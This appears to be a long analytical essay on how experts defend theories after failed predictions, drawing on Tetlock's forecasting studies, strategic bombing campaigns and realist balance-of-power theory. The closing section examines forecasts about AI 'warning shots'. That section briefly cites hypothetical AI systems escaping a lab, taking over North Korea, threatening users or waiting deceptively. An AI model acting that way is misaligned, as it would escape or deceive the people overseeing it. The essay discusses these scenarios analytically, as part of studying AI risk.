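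A planner who excuses a failed forecast by saying that wars are unpredictable also undermines his other forecasts. If nobody can predict wars, he should not have been 90% sure, and he should be equally modest about his next forecast and about the ones that came true. Collins notes that forecasters who began by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded by the end like sceptics about forecasting itself.

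The intelligence chief's excuse defends his decision to mobilise but not the theory behind it. He may have been right to mobilise on a 10% chance of invasion. But if his theory of the enemy's intentions made an invasion 80% likely, the fact that none came still counts against the theory.

Tetlock responded to the complaints by rescoring the forecasts, giving partial credit for near misses and making allowances for hard questions and for errors on the side of caution. Hedgehogs gained from some of these changes, but only implausibly large adjustments brought them level with foxes. Others protested that the deep trends they had identified would take longer to show than the questions allowed. That might be true of one hedgehog, but hedgehogs held conflicting ideologies, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run too.

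Many experts misremembered their forecasts, so they did not need an excuse for being wrong. They recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and they recalled their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. These memory errors are another reason to write predictions down.

### "It almost happened"

The near-miss defence is the most revealing, because Tetlock could observe experts both accepting and rejecting near misses. He reported two studies in a 1998 paper subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". In one, experts tended to reject near misses, points at which history might easily have gone another way, when accepting them would have undermined their favoured explanation of the past. In the other, experts whose forecasts had failed embraced near misses that protected the forecasts. Both tendencies were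 stronger in people who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

In the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence, 49.4% voted for it and 50.6% against. Someone who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly say that it almost did. By the same reasoning, someone who had predicted that Canada would hold together was almost wrong and should take only a little credit. Experts seldom applied the argument in both directions. Collins writes that they asked for leniency over their own near misses, but almost none asked for it on behalf of other forecasters.

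Experts can have good reason for these defences, because a theory is supposed to help them judge which alternative outcomes nearly happened. Someone with good grounds to think nuclear deterrence is robust should doubt that the Cold War nearly ended in nuclear war, just as an engineer who trusts a bridge doubts that it nearly fell down. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock asks whether the defences are rational, and distinguishes judgements that follow from an expert's general outlook from those that depend on the facts of each episode.

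Hedgehogs gave a similar justification for scrutinising unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. They said that established knowledge deserves protection from weak challenges. This policy is reasonable, but anyone who follows it should still change their mind when a challenge is strong. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs responded less than foxes to the quality of the evidence against them, which suggests that many were protecting their conclusions as well as their standards.

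### Stubbornness without a motive

Gershman, a psychologist who works on Bayesian models of the mind, argues that people can stubbornly hold on to a theory after its predictions fail without doing so to protect themselves. They need only a strong prior belief in the core claim and a few auxiliary hypotheses that fit the failure well. He relies on Strevens's formula and treats the failure as certain whenever an assumption is false.

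The result depends heavily on treating a false assumption as certain to produce the failure. With the prior probabilities from the lunar example, the formula lowers the core claim's probability from 0.9 to 0.78. If a false assumption would have produced the failure only half the time, while a false core claim still guaranteed it, that probability would drop to 0.64. People who think of causes as always producing their effects will therefore find it easier to blame an assumption.

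Gershman gives evidence that people tend to explain failures by hidden causes rather than chance. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Gershman also argues that people consider a few specific explanations, as a strategist might when asked why sanctions failed. He takes as a sign of this an experiment in which adults suggested rules that might describe a set of numbers between 1 and 1,000, and 83% of their rules covered a fifth of the range or less.

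An experiment he ran with colleagues is closer to the strategist's position. Players repeatedly chose between two mines, each with its own fixed chance of yielding gold rather than rocks. In one version a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, and in the other a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. Nobody told the players when this had happened. Rocks were weaker evidence of a bad mine when a bandit might have put them there, so players should have partly discounted them. They did learn more from bad results in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, but they also showed an overall bias towards optimism that the possible interference did not explain.

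A strategist who believes that opponents are sabotaging her plan is like a player who has been warned about the bandit. She may be right to learn little from failure, provided she has some reason to believe this.

Gershman doesn't deny that people also reason in self-serving ways. He says it is an open question whether they are rational in the way he describes, and that a proper test would measure the available hypotheses, their priors and their likelihoods separately beforehand. Nobody had done this systematically when he wrote.

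Tetlock's results, however, are hard to reconcile with Gershman's account. He used each expert's own prior and likelihoods to calculate how much that expert should have changed their mind, so a strong prior cannot explain why hedgehogs made only 19% of the required change. The best reply is that experts learned something after making their forecasts that changed what the outcome meant, such as that the sanctions had leaked. Some surely did, but such discoveries should sometimes have undermined successful predictions too, by showing that they had come true for the wrong reason.

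### How to tell the two accounts apart

If experts question a theory's conditions only after it fails, that is some reason for suspicion, but less than it seems, because the result is itself evidence about whether the conditions were met. Suppose an adviser thinks her theory of sanctions has a 70% chance of being true and, independently, that there is a 60% chance the target's neighbours will enforce the sanctions. The target will negotiate if the theory is true and the sanctions are enforced, and otherwise has a 10% chance of negotiating anyway. If it negotiates, she should think it 92% likely that the neighbours enforced the sanctions. If it refuses, she should think it only 31% likely. She can therefore honestly doubt the enforcement after a failure and take it for granted after a success.

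The test works better when experts already know the facts about enforcement. Researchers could give two groups the same customs records, showing that half the banned cargo got through, then tell one group that the sanctions had worked and the other that they had failed. If experts call half-enforcement an unfair test only when their prediction has failed, the records cannot be the reason for their objection. The same reasoning applies to the Quebec referendum, where everyone knew the count.

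Researchers could also rule out an expert's excuse and see whether her confidence falls. Gershman advises people who want to change a believer's mind to challenge the auxiliary hypotheses one by one, since attacking the core claim directly will achieve little. On his account, an adviser who blamed the failure of sanctions on poor enforcement should lose confidence in her theory when she learns that the neighbours stopped every truck. If she stays just as confident, saying first that the sanctions will work later and then that a shock intervened, she has more explanations available than his account allows, because he assumes that only a few are plausible to begin with.

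A third kind of evidence is whether people avoid learning the truth. Gershman describes a study in which participants ranked their own intelligence and attractiveness and then received feedback. They discounted bad news more than good news, which Gershman thinks they might do honestly if they doubted its source. But participants who believed they were near the bottom would pay not to learn their true rank. Someone who cared only about accuracy could ignore unreliable feedback without paying, so paying to avoid it suggests a wish to be spared bad news.

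Both accounts are probably partly right. Bayes's theorem justifies some resistance to failed predictions, but hedgehogs resist much more than it justifies. No one has measured how much of the excess comes from self-protection and how much from honest errors of reasoning. Collins reports one such error, which is that few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously considered how likely an outcome would be if their own view was wrong. Someone who never considers this will underestimate how strongly a failed prediction counts against their view, even with no pride at stake.

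### When an organisation depends on the strategy

An individual expert mostly risks embarrassment, but an organisation may also risk its budget. Suppose a think tank has raised five million dollars to promote sanctions. It has hired sanctions specialists, and its director regularly discusses sanctions on television. If it decides that sanctions don't work, it loses donors and staff at once, while the benefit of better policy goes mostly to other people. If it blames weak enforcement instead, it can even raise more money by arguing for a bigger programme.

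Experts can keep defending a strategy after its predictions fail without being dishonest. In an office that administers sanctions, for example, employees who lose faith in sanctions tend to leave, and people who believe in them apply for the vacancies. After ten years, the whole staff may sincerely believe that sanctions work.

Outsiders do little to correct this. Tetlock found that more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media, and LeCompte explains that the public, unable to track forecasts, judges experts by fame or institution. In *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson argues that academic journals hold an open competition, but scholars do not win it by forecasting accurately. He finds it suspicious that hedgehogs show so little interest in better tests. He adds that conditional forecasts can be scored by counting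 only those whose conditions come true, though this takes many more forecasts.

Dan Gardner and Tetlock expected resistance to any such scoring. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), they suggest that open records of accuracy threaten people whose status rests on reputation, and that those people can see the threat. They saw some hope in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since proposed that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets with each other, with "Lakatosian scorecards" giving them an incentive to honour the bets.

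It can be too easy to explain experts' claims by their incentives, though. Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that they made bold forecasts to attract reporters, not to be accurate. But Tetlock found no apparent connection between this motive and whether an expert was a hedgehog or how accurate the forecasts were. Critics also have incentives. An air force may have reasons to say that bombing was never properly tried, and the army competing for its budget has reasons to disagree.

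### Why a convenient excuse may still be true

Le Verrier had built his career on Newton's theory, so he had a personal reason to defend it. That might explain why he preferred to blame an unseen planet rather than the theory, but it did not affect whether the planet existed, and he was right about Neptune.

Stubborn people can also be useful to a group. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled each other out. A ministry may therefore do quite well if it consults several hedgehogs with opposing theories, but probably not if it relies on only one.

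Open-mindedness is not a complete remedy either. Tetlock asked some experts to consider in detail the ways Quebec might or might not leave Canada, and to give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, who found too many of the stories convincing. A fox who listens sympathetically to every account of how a strategy nearly worked could also be convinced by too many of them.

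An official who hears a self-serving excuse can still use probability to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose an honest group would blame weak enforcement nine times out of ten when enforcement was weak, and once in ten when it was strong. Hearing the excuse from that group should multiply the official's odds on weak enforcement by nine. If a group would give the excuse in either case, hearing it is no reason to raise or lower the odds, and the official should ask for the customs records.

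## Whether repairs to failed strategies paid off: strategic bombing and realism

Some excuses for failed strategies are eventually tested. If airmen blame a failed campaign on a shortage of bombers, a later air force may have plenty, and its results will show how good the excuse was. Few strategies last long enough for this to happen more than once, but air forces have been revising strategic bombing and trying it again since the First World War. Scholars have also spent decades revising the realist theory that states act together against whichever state becomes too strong.

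### Breaking an enemy from the air

Strategic bombing means attacking a country's cities, industry or government rather than its army in the field. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), traces the idea to the trench stalemate of the First World War, which soldiers were desperate never to repeat. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers could fly over the trenches and make civilians suffer until they forced their government to seek peace. Hugh Trenchard, who ran Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. American airmen put more faith in destroying the few factories that the rest of a war economy depended on.

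Advocates of strategic bombing shared the core claim that air attack can defeat a country by breaking its will or its capacity to fight. Having two alternatives protected the theory from the start, because if bombing did not frighten a country into surrender, they could say it was wearing down the factories.

German bombers killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, but Britain did not make peace. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, lists this campaign among the famous failures of military coercion, along with Germany's attempt in 1917. Supporters of bombing could reply that Germany had sent too few bombers carrying too little, and Britain and the United States were about to send many more.

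### More bombers and better targets

The RAF's early raids had not been a fair test either. In August 1941 a British civil servant, David Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs taken during their raids. Only about a third of the crews who said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. The RAF largely stopped trying to hit individual factories at night and set out to burn cities instead.

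Arthur Harris, who took over the RAF's bombers in February 1942, made a prediction with an unusually specific date. In December 1943 he told the Air Ministry that his Lancasters alone could devastate Germany enough by 1 April 1944 to make surrender inevitable. His crews attacked Berlin all winter and suffered heavy losses. Germany fought on for thirteen months after his deadline, until Allied armies had overrun it. According to *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, the RAF dropped 755,531 tons of bombs on ten categories of target in Germany.

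Harris maintained after the war that strategic bombing would have succeeded with more bombers, sooner. He may have been right, but like the claim that forty deaths were too few to produce a law, this excuse can't be tested unless someone says how many would have been enough.

American commanders had more success when they changed their targets. In 1943 they attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60 bombers on each of two days. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German factories and questioned officials, found no evidence that these raids had measurably reduced essential war production. In May 1944 the Americans began bombing synthetic oil plants. The survey reported that Germany's monthly output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. The shortage grounded German aircraft and left new pilots little chance to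 train.

The oil campaign is a good example of a progressive repair. Its planners expected a specific shortage with specific effects, and both occurred. But this supported only the claim about capacity. The survey found that bombing made German civilians miserable and less confident of victory, but that they mostly kept working while they had the means. It still judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, so airmen could quote it as a vindication, although Douhet had promised much more than help for an invading army.

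### Whether politicians held the airmen back

From March 1965 to November 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson intensified the bombing gradually and put some targets off limits, partly for fear of bringing China into the war. North Vietnam kept supporting the war in the South, and many air commanders blamed Johnson's restrictions for this.

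The complaint about restrictions on bombing North Vietnam had merit for the early months, but the restrictions later loosened. In August 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had approved 302 of the 359 targets recommended by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Commanders could answer that the slow start had given North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build up its air defences.

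Their explanation implied that bombing with fewer restrictions would work, and President Richard Nixon came close to testing this in 1972. After North Vietnam invaded the South that spring with tanks and heavy artillery, American aircraft mined Haiphong harbour and attacked supply lines in Operation Linebacker. In December heavy bombers struck around Hanoi in Linebacker II. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, and airmen who had blamed Johnson felt vindicated.

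Pape thinks they drew the wrong lesson. He compares the two periods to find what could explain the different results. North Vietnam was about as determined in 1972 as before, and American resolve had, if anything, declined. Neither side's interests had changed in a way that would explain the result. North Vietnamese civilians had become less vulnerable to air attack, and the Americans bombed nearly the same military targets as before.

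Pape argues that the important change was how North Vietnam fought. The guerrillas of the 1960s needed few supplies from the North, but an invading army needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition, and bombing could interrupt their delivery. He concludes that bombing coerces an enemy when it makes the enemy's military plan unworkable, and that hurting civilians adds little.

It's also unclear how much the bombing achieved. Negotiators had agreed on most of the terms in October, before the December raids. The agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, which North Vietnam conquered in 1975. The prediction that less restricted bombing would succeed came true, but this was a poor test of it because North Vietnam's strategy and the terms on offer had also changed.

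### Precision and the inner ring

Colonel John Warden, an American air force planner, repaired the theory in a more original way. He pictured a country as five concentric rings, with its leadership at the centre, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then transport, the population, and finally the armed forces. Earlier bombers had been too inaccurate to hit the centre. He thought aircraft with precise weapons could paralyse a country by striking its leaders and essential systems directly. This was a new prediction, that a few accurate strikes would achieve what huge fleets had not.

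After Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, Warden's staff drew up a plan for about a week of attacks on 84 targets, which they called Instant Thunder to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder. The campaign that began in January 1991 lasted longer and included heavy attacks on the Iraqi army, which Warden had wanted to leave mostly alone. Bombing quickly cut off Baghdad's electricity. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power and in contact with his forces, and most of his troops left Kuwait only after five weeks of bombing, when a ground offensive was imminent or under way. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the air force commissioned, found that the attacks on leadership and communications achieved less than the planners had hoped.

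Pape adds that advocates of strategic bombing got Iraq's power plants onto the target list partly because American defence officials had forgotten that similar attacks had failed in Korea and Vietnam. A strategy can survive without repair if people forget its earlier failures.

Warden's supporters could fairly say that nobody had known where Saddam was. That excuse was not available in the war that began on 28 February 2026, because American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Farley (2026) says the strikes targeted the "inner ring" of the country's leadership. Jan (2026) recounts in *‘Destruction is not the same as political success’* that President Donald Trump called on Iranians to "take over your government". According to a Stimson Center analysis (2026), the reasoning was that killing Iran's leaders and damaging the government's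 instruments of control would leave it weak enough for the population to revolt.

Early in the war, a contributor to a Brookings discussion observed that the strike had neither toppled Iran's government nor set off an immediate wave of opposition. CBS News reported that the military and senior clerics still held power. These reports count against the prediction of a quick collapse, but not against one that allows months or years. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) also describes the campaign's stated aims as shifting between Iran's nuclear facilities, its missiles and the "liberation" of its people. A supporter can therefore judge the campaign by whichever aim it came closest to achieving.

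### Counting the cases

Two studies have tried to test bombing systematically across several wars. Pape studied Japan, Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Germany at length and coded a wider set of air campaigns in an appendix. He counts coercion as successful only if the target gives in while it can still fight. The bombing of Germany failed by this standard because the Allies had to conquer the country. The Strategic Bombing Survey could call air power decisive in the same war because it assessed whether bombing had helped to win it.

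In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) looked for every attempt to coerce a country through air power between 1917 and 1999, including threats. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), they counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36%) succeeded and 34 failed. Horowitz and Reiter used probit analysis, which estimates how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no result. Attackers were more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable and less likely when they demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference, nor did whether the target was a democracy.

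The result for civilians counts against Douhet and Trenchard. If bombing worked by breaking civilian will, countries with more exposed civilians should have given in more often. The result for military vulnerability supports Pape, but less than it would if all the cases were new, because Horowitz and Reiter's period includes the wars from which he developed his theory. Knowing that a country gave in also makes it easier to judge that it was militarily vulnerable. The early months in Iran fitted the finding about leadership, and they came too late to have influenced it.

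The 36% figure alone is weak evidence of how much bombing contributes, because some of the 19 governments might have conceded anyway, and some of the 34 failures were attempts to obtain things no threat could have obtained. Pape points out that coercion is usually harder than deterrence, because a government tends to value what it already holds more than the attacker does.

### Who gets the credit for Kosovo

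In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo. Many allied officials expected him to yield within days. When he didn't, NATO sent more aircraft and widened its targets to include bridges and power stations. He gave in after 78 days, without a ground invasion. The British military historian John Keegan, who had doubted that bombing could do this, wrote that he had been wrong.

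But several other things had happened by then. NATO governments were discussing an invasion more seriously. Russia, which Milošević had counted on for support, was pressing him to settle. Kosovo Albanian fighters had started an offensive, and NATO had dropped some of its earlier demands, including free movement for its troops throughout Yugoslavia. Any of these might explain why he gave in when he did.

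Kosovo also poses a problem for Pape's theory. If bombing works by making an enemy's military plan unworkable, it should have badly damaged the Serbian army in Kosovo, yet investigators later found far fewer wrecked tanks than NATO had announced. Pape can point to the threat of invasion, which would have made the army's position hopeless. That may be right, but he chose this explanation after the result, and it is as hard to check as the airmen's belief that Milošević feared heavier bombing. Duhem's problem applies to successes too, because when several causes could have produced a success, the success does not show which one did.

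Critics of air power can also protect their claims from counterexamples. Pape told CBS News that states had spent more than a century trying to topple governments with air power alone and that "it has never worked". Because some other cause nearly always helps to bring down a government, the word "alone" lets a critic discount almost any success. Andy Owen, writing in *The New World*, for example, calls the bombing a critical factor in Milošević's downfall but notes that elections and a popular uprising removed him more than a year later. An article in Military Strategy Magazine similarly complains that the verdict depends on what people count as air power and as regime change.

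Some repairs have done better than others. A review in the New Statesman (2017) concludes that a century of searching for the right aircraft and weapon has not produced the political results theorists hoped for. That is a fair judgment of Douhet's claim about civilian will, which has failed even with more bombers, fewer restrictions and better aim. The claim about capacity has done better, chiefly where bombing deprived an army of something it needed at the time. Pape's version keeps only that part, so it is closer to a rival theory than to another repair.

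### The balance that did not form

Realists hold that states compete for power and security because no world government protects them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed the version called neorealism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He called this lack of a higher authority anarchy and argued that it pushes states to balance, which means to arm themselves or form alliances against a state that becomes too powerful. The opposite is to "bandwagon", or join the stronger side. Waltz wrote that balancing would prevail wherever there was anarchy and states wished to survive.

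The Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz argued that other powers, alone or together, would balance American power. That same year, the realist Christopher Layne expected new great powers to end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. During the 1990s, however, no major powers formed an alliance against the United States. NATO, which some realists had expected to break up, took in new members.

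In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) answered that the balance of power would return. Realist theory could predict that it would return but not when, a limitation he thought common in the social sciences. He explained the delay by arguing that earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance, while the Cold War had left only one. The new balance might seem slow to arrive to people living through the change, he wrote, but in historical perspective it would come "in the blink of an eye".

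Waltz's "not yet" had no time limit, but he also made testable predictions. He expected the new balance to emerge in Asia, not Europe, with China becoming a great power almost without trying, and he warned that American policy was pushing Russia towards China. These three predictions have held up well. But he also thought that Japan would find it hard to go on without nuclear weapons, and a quarter of a century later it still had none.

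How much credit the theory deserves for predicting China's rise is debatable. Layne later suggested that this rise might gradually be fulfilling the prediction. But anyone who expected China's economy to keep growing would have expected its power to grow too, even without a theory of balancing. The theory's distinctive prediction was that China and others would arm and form alliances because American power was unchecked.

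Waltz's treatment of NATO is less convincing. He attributed the mistaken forecast of NATO's end to "an underestimation of America's folly", not to a fault in realist theory. He argued that a country without rivals can follow its own impulses. If so, realism was compatible with both NATO's survival and its disappearance, and the forecast should have been less confident.

### Threats and soft balancing

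Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) had already offered another repair. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and found that states balanced against threats rather than power alone, so a state's intentions mattered as well as its strength. This explained why so many countries had sided with the United States in the Cold War, although its coalition was much stronger than the Soviet one. It could also explain why other states did not balance against the United States in the 1990s, if they did not think it meant to attack them.

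Walt's version implied that governments would start to balance if American behaviour alarmed them. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over the objections of France, Germany and Russia, but those countries did not form a military alliance against it. Several scholars argued that they were balancing in a milder way. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, observed that none of the second-rank powers feared for its existence, so they used temporary coalitions and bargaining in the United Nations to restrain the United States. Robert Pape, who also studied bombing, warned in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that soft balancing could lay the basis for military balancing if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies.

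The word "could" makes this claim hard to refute, and how far the administration kept up those policies is debatable. Still, France returned to NATO's integrated military command in 2009, which would be an unlikely step for a country moving towards an alliance against the United States.

The most careful test of soft balancing was Brooks and Wohlforth's *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005). They counted an action as soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, because otherwise the term could describe any disagreement. They proposed four ordinary explanations for such actions: economic interest, regional security, disputes over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They found no support for soft balancing in any of the cases its supporters cited most often, which were Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme, its partnerships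 with China and India, European military cooperation, and opposition to the Iraq war.

They also point out that American allies were difficult long before 1991. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and undermined the dollar by buying gold from the US Treasury, and Washington's main European allies would not help it in Vietnam. If allies behaved like this while the Soviet Union checked American power, similar behaviour in 2003 is weak evidence that they were reacting to unchecked power. Realists can even explain such behaviour in opposite ways. John Mearsheimer, whose version of realism doesn't predict balancing against a distant power like the United States, thought the allies had grown more independent because they feared America would leave.

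Soft balancing fits the early twentieth century better. The historian Max Paul Friedman and the political scientist Tom Long, in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, found that Latin American states tried to stop American interventions in that period by establishing international norms against them. Scholars had devised the concept to explain events after the Cold War, so this earlier case gives it some independent support. But those states, unlike France and Germany in 2003, faced repeated military intervention. The case shows that weak states may resist a real threat by diplomatic means, which is closer to Walt's theory than to Waltz's.

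### Whether realism was degenerating

Political scientists had already argued over whether such repairs were legitimate by the time of the Iraq war. The main criticism came from Vasquez (1997), whose *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* applied Lakatos's standards to the research that followed Waltz's claim about balancing. Vasquez looked for repairs that explained away awkward evidence and predicted nothing new. He also looked for signs that the programme had come to contain contradictory hypotheses, so that one was likely to succeed whatever happened.

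Vasquez thought balance-of-threat theory showed all these signs of degeneration. Walt had found that states did not balance against power, which contradicted Waltz, but he called his theory a refinement. Randall Schweller then argued in 1994 that states more often bandwagon, usually for gain, and presented this as truer to realism than Waltz's view. He used "bandwagoning" more broadly than Walt, to mean almost any decision to side with a stronger state. As a result, realists could cite support for some version of their theory whether states opposed power, opposed threats or joined the strong.

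Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder had dealt with another awkward case in 1990, the slowness of Britain, France and the Soviet Union to combine against Germany in the 1930s. They proposed that when there are several great powers, states sometimes leave resistance to others ("buck-passing") and sometimes follow reckless allies into war ("chain-ganging"), depending on whether they think attack or defence has the advantage. Vasquez saw this as an excuse for a failure that should have counted against Waltz's theory. He also noted that Britain was more hesitant about going to war in 1914, their example of chain-ganging, than in 1939, their example of buck-passing. His judgement seems too harsh, because their theory gives a condition for each kind of behaviour. Evidence can therefore count against it, as his own objection shows.

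Vasquez had a stronger case in a dispute over European history. The historian Paul Schroeder reviewed the period from 1648 to 1945 and found that states facing a dominant power often hid from the danger or joined the stronger side. Many left the first coalition against revolutionary France after 1793, and later resisted Napoleon largely because he kept attacking them. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that all these strategies were compatible with neorealism, but conceded that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz's own theory. Vasquez compared their defence to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose".

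### Why the same standards gave different verdicts

The replies to Vasquez appeared with his article. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, accepted Lakatos's standards but said that Vasquez had misstated them and had confused neorealism with the claim that balancing is common. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, also accused him of distorting Lakatos, and objected to his grouping traditional and structural realists in one programme despite their different assumptions. Waltz added that the final test of a theory is how well it explains, not what it predicts. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, rejected the standards themselves, arguing that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model. He regarded disagreement among realists as healthy and thought that Vasquez had overlooked much of their best work.

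Schroeder's evidence seriously damages neorealism if the theory's core is that anarchy makes states balance. It does little damage if the core is only that anarchy makes states look after their own security, because balancing, hiding and bandwagoning all fit that claim. Lakatos left it to scientists to decide what to treat as the core. Physicists agreed that Newton's laws belonged there, but realists have no such agreement, so each critic and defender could choose what to include.

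If neorealism's core is broad enough that the theory doesn't depend on balancing, however, its defenders can't count it as a success when states do balance. Waltz seems to have wanted to count balancing as evidence for his theory without counting bandwagoning as evidence against it. In 2000 he wrote that bandwagoning would not refute balance-of-power theory even if it turned out to be more common, and he called the contrary view "the numerical fallacy". On the next page he described the recurrence of balancing as impressive evidence for the theory.

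Waltz has a partial defence, because a cause can be real even if it usually doesn't produce its effect. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it. But doctors know this because they can compare smokers with non-smokers. Waltz could not compare anarchy with its absence, since there has never been a world government. The best available comparison is between times when power was more and less concentrated, and the slow balancing against American dominance after 1991 is awkward for his theory. He attributed it to the shortage of other great powers. He may well be correct, but then the theory predicts slow balancing just when one state is strongest.

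Scholars also disagreed about what counted as new. Vasquez found it unsurprising that states oppose threats and said nobody needed realism to learn it. But Walt had developed his argument mainly from the Middle East and then applied it to the Cold War alliances. Everyone already knew about those alliances, so they could count as new only under Zahar's definition, and only if Walt had not designed his theory to explain them. His critics could only guess how much he had the Cold War in mind when he devised the theory.

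In *Beyond Lakatos*, Abe (2010) argues that political scientists often misread Lakatos as offering a way to choose between theories, when he was mostly content to record how well programmes had done. That helps explain why the dispute was not resolved. Both positions have some basis in Lakatos. Vasquez treated a poor record as a reason to stop putting resources into research on balancing, while the Elmans had argued in 1995 that scholars should keep Waltz's theory until a better one replaced it.

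Vasquez objected that waiting for a replacement favours whichever theory is already dominant, especially if its supporters pay little attention to rivals. He asked scholars to say in advance where realist and non-realist explanations would differ. Brooks and Wohlforth later did something similar for soft balancing, and their four ordinary explanations did better in every case they examined. But those explanations account for particular disputes and don't form a general theory of when states will combine against a stronger one, so a realist who follows Lakatos can accept all of Brooks and Wohlforth's findings and still keep realism's core.

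## What was predicted about AI warning shots and capability demonstrations

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence predicted that governments would take the danger seriously once an AI system did something alarming. The main forecasts date from 2017 to early 2026. Few of them specified how alarming the event had to be or what officials would then do. Waltz left a similar gap when he didn't say how soon a balance against American power would form, which let him go on expecting one.

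### Harm and display

These forecasts contain two theories. The first, H, is that visible harm from AI creates the political will to restrain it. The second, D, is that governments will act once a capability demonstration shows them what an AI system can do, even if nobody has been hurt.

The two theories rely on different causes, so either could be true while the other is false. A harmful incident has victims, and voters and courts can ask who was to blame. After a harmless demonstration, officials have to infer a future danger, and some will see an opportunity instead. A general who watches an AI system break into a power company's network may want a system like it.

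People often blur warning shots and capability demonstrations. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, gives an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Neither event would have to hurt anyone. Other writers use "warning shot" for anything that makes extreme risks vivid, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

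This broad usage makes it easy to switch theories after a prediction fails. Someone who wrongly predicted that a deadly accident would lead to a law could point to the government summits that followed ChatGPT and say that warning shots do work, even though the summits are evidence about D, not H.

### Forecasts that harm would be enough

On 26 March 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked an online forum for AI safety research, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He defined a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. To count, the event would have to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. In his example, an AI system about as clever as a very smart politician escapes and takes over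 North Korea before anyone stops it.

He thought such events unlikely because he expected few systems to be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed at conquest, and those few would have reason to wait. He gave a probability of about 5% to the scenario he found most plausible, in which a system gambles on a conquest that will probably fail.

Kokotajlo's definition of a warning shot includes the effect he wanted to forecast. If an AI system took over a country and sceptics didn't change their minds, the event wouldn't count as a warning shot, so nobody could observe a warning shot that failed to persuade people. To test whether alarming events change minds, one has to define the events without mentioning how people react.

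One reply to *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* predicted that AI employees would embezzle funds, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert, and that such failures would "make it clear to most people that there is a serious problem". This forecast is about public opinion and could come true without any parliament acting, so its success would support only the first steps of the argument from harm to a law. The reply also cautioned that if developers gradually eliminate the clumsy failures, only patient and deceptive systems may remain, and the earlier failures will have warned only people willing to generalise from them.

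A forum user called lc made a bolder forecast on 14 June 2022 in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022). lc argued that if the media could squarely blame a big technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths, the result would be "a near shutdown of AI research". At the least, lc expected the American government to place heavy burdens on anyone trying to build something similar. When a commenter asked what this would look like, lc suggested a range from the approvals that biotechnology companies need to the hurdles that a new nuclear fusion company would face.

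The argument rests on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. In lc's view, the accident let anti-nuclear activists get nuclear power regulated so heavily that new plants no longer made financial sense. COVID-19 killed millions but had no similar effect on virus research. The reason, according to lc, is that the public saw the pandemic as natural, whereas people would have a company to blame for an AI disaster.

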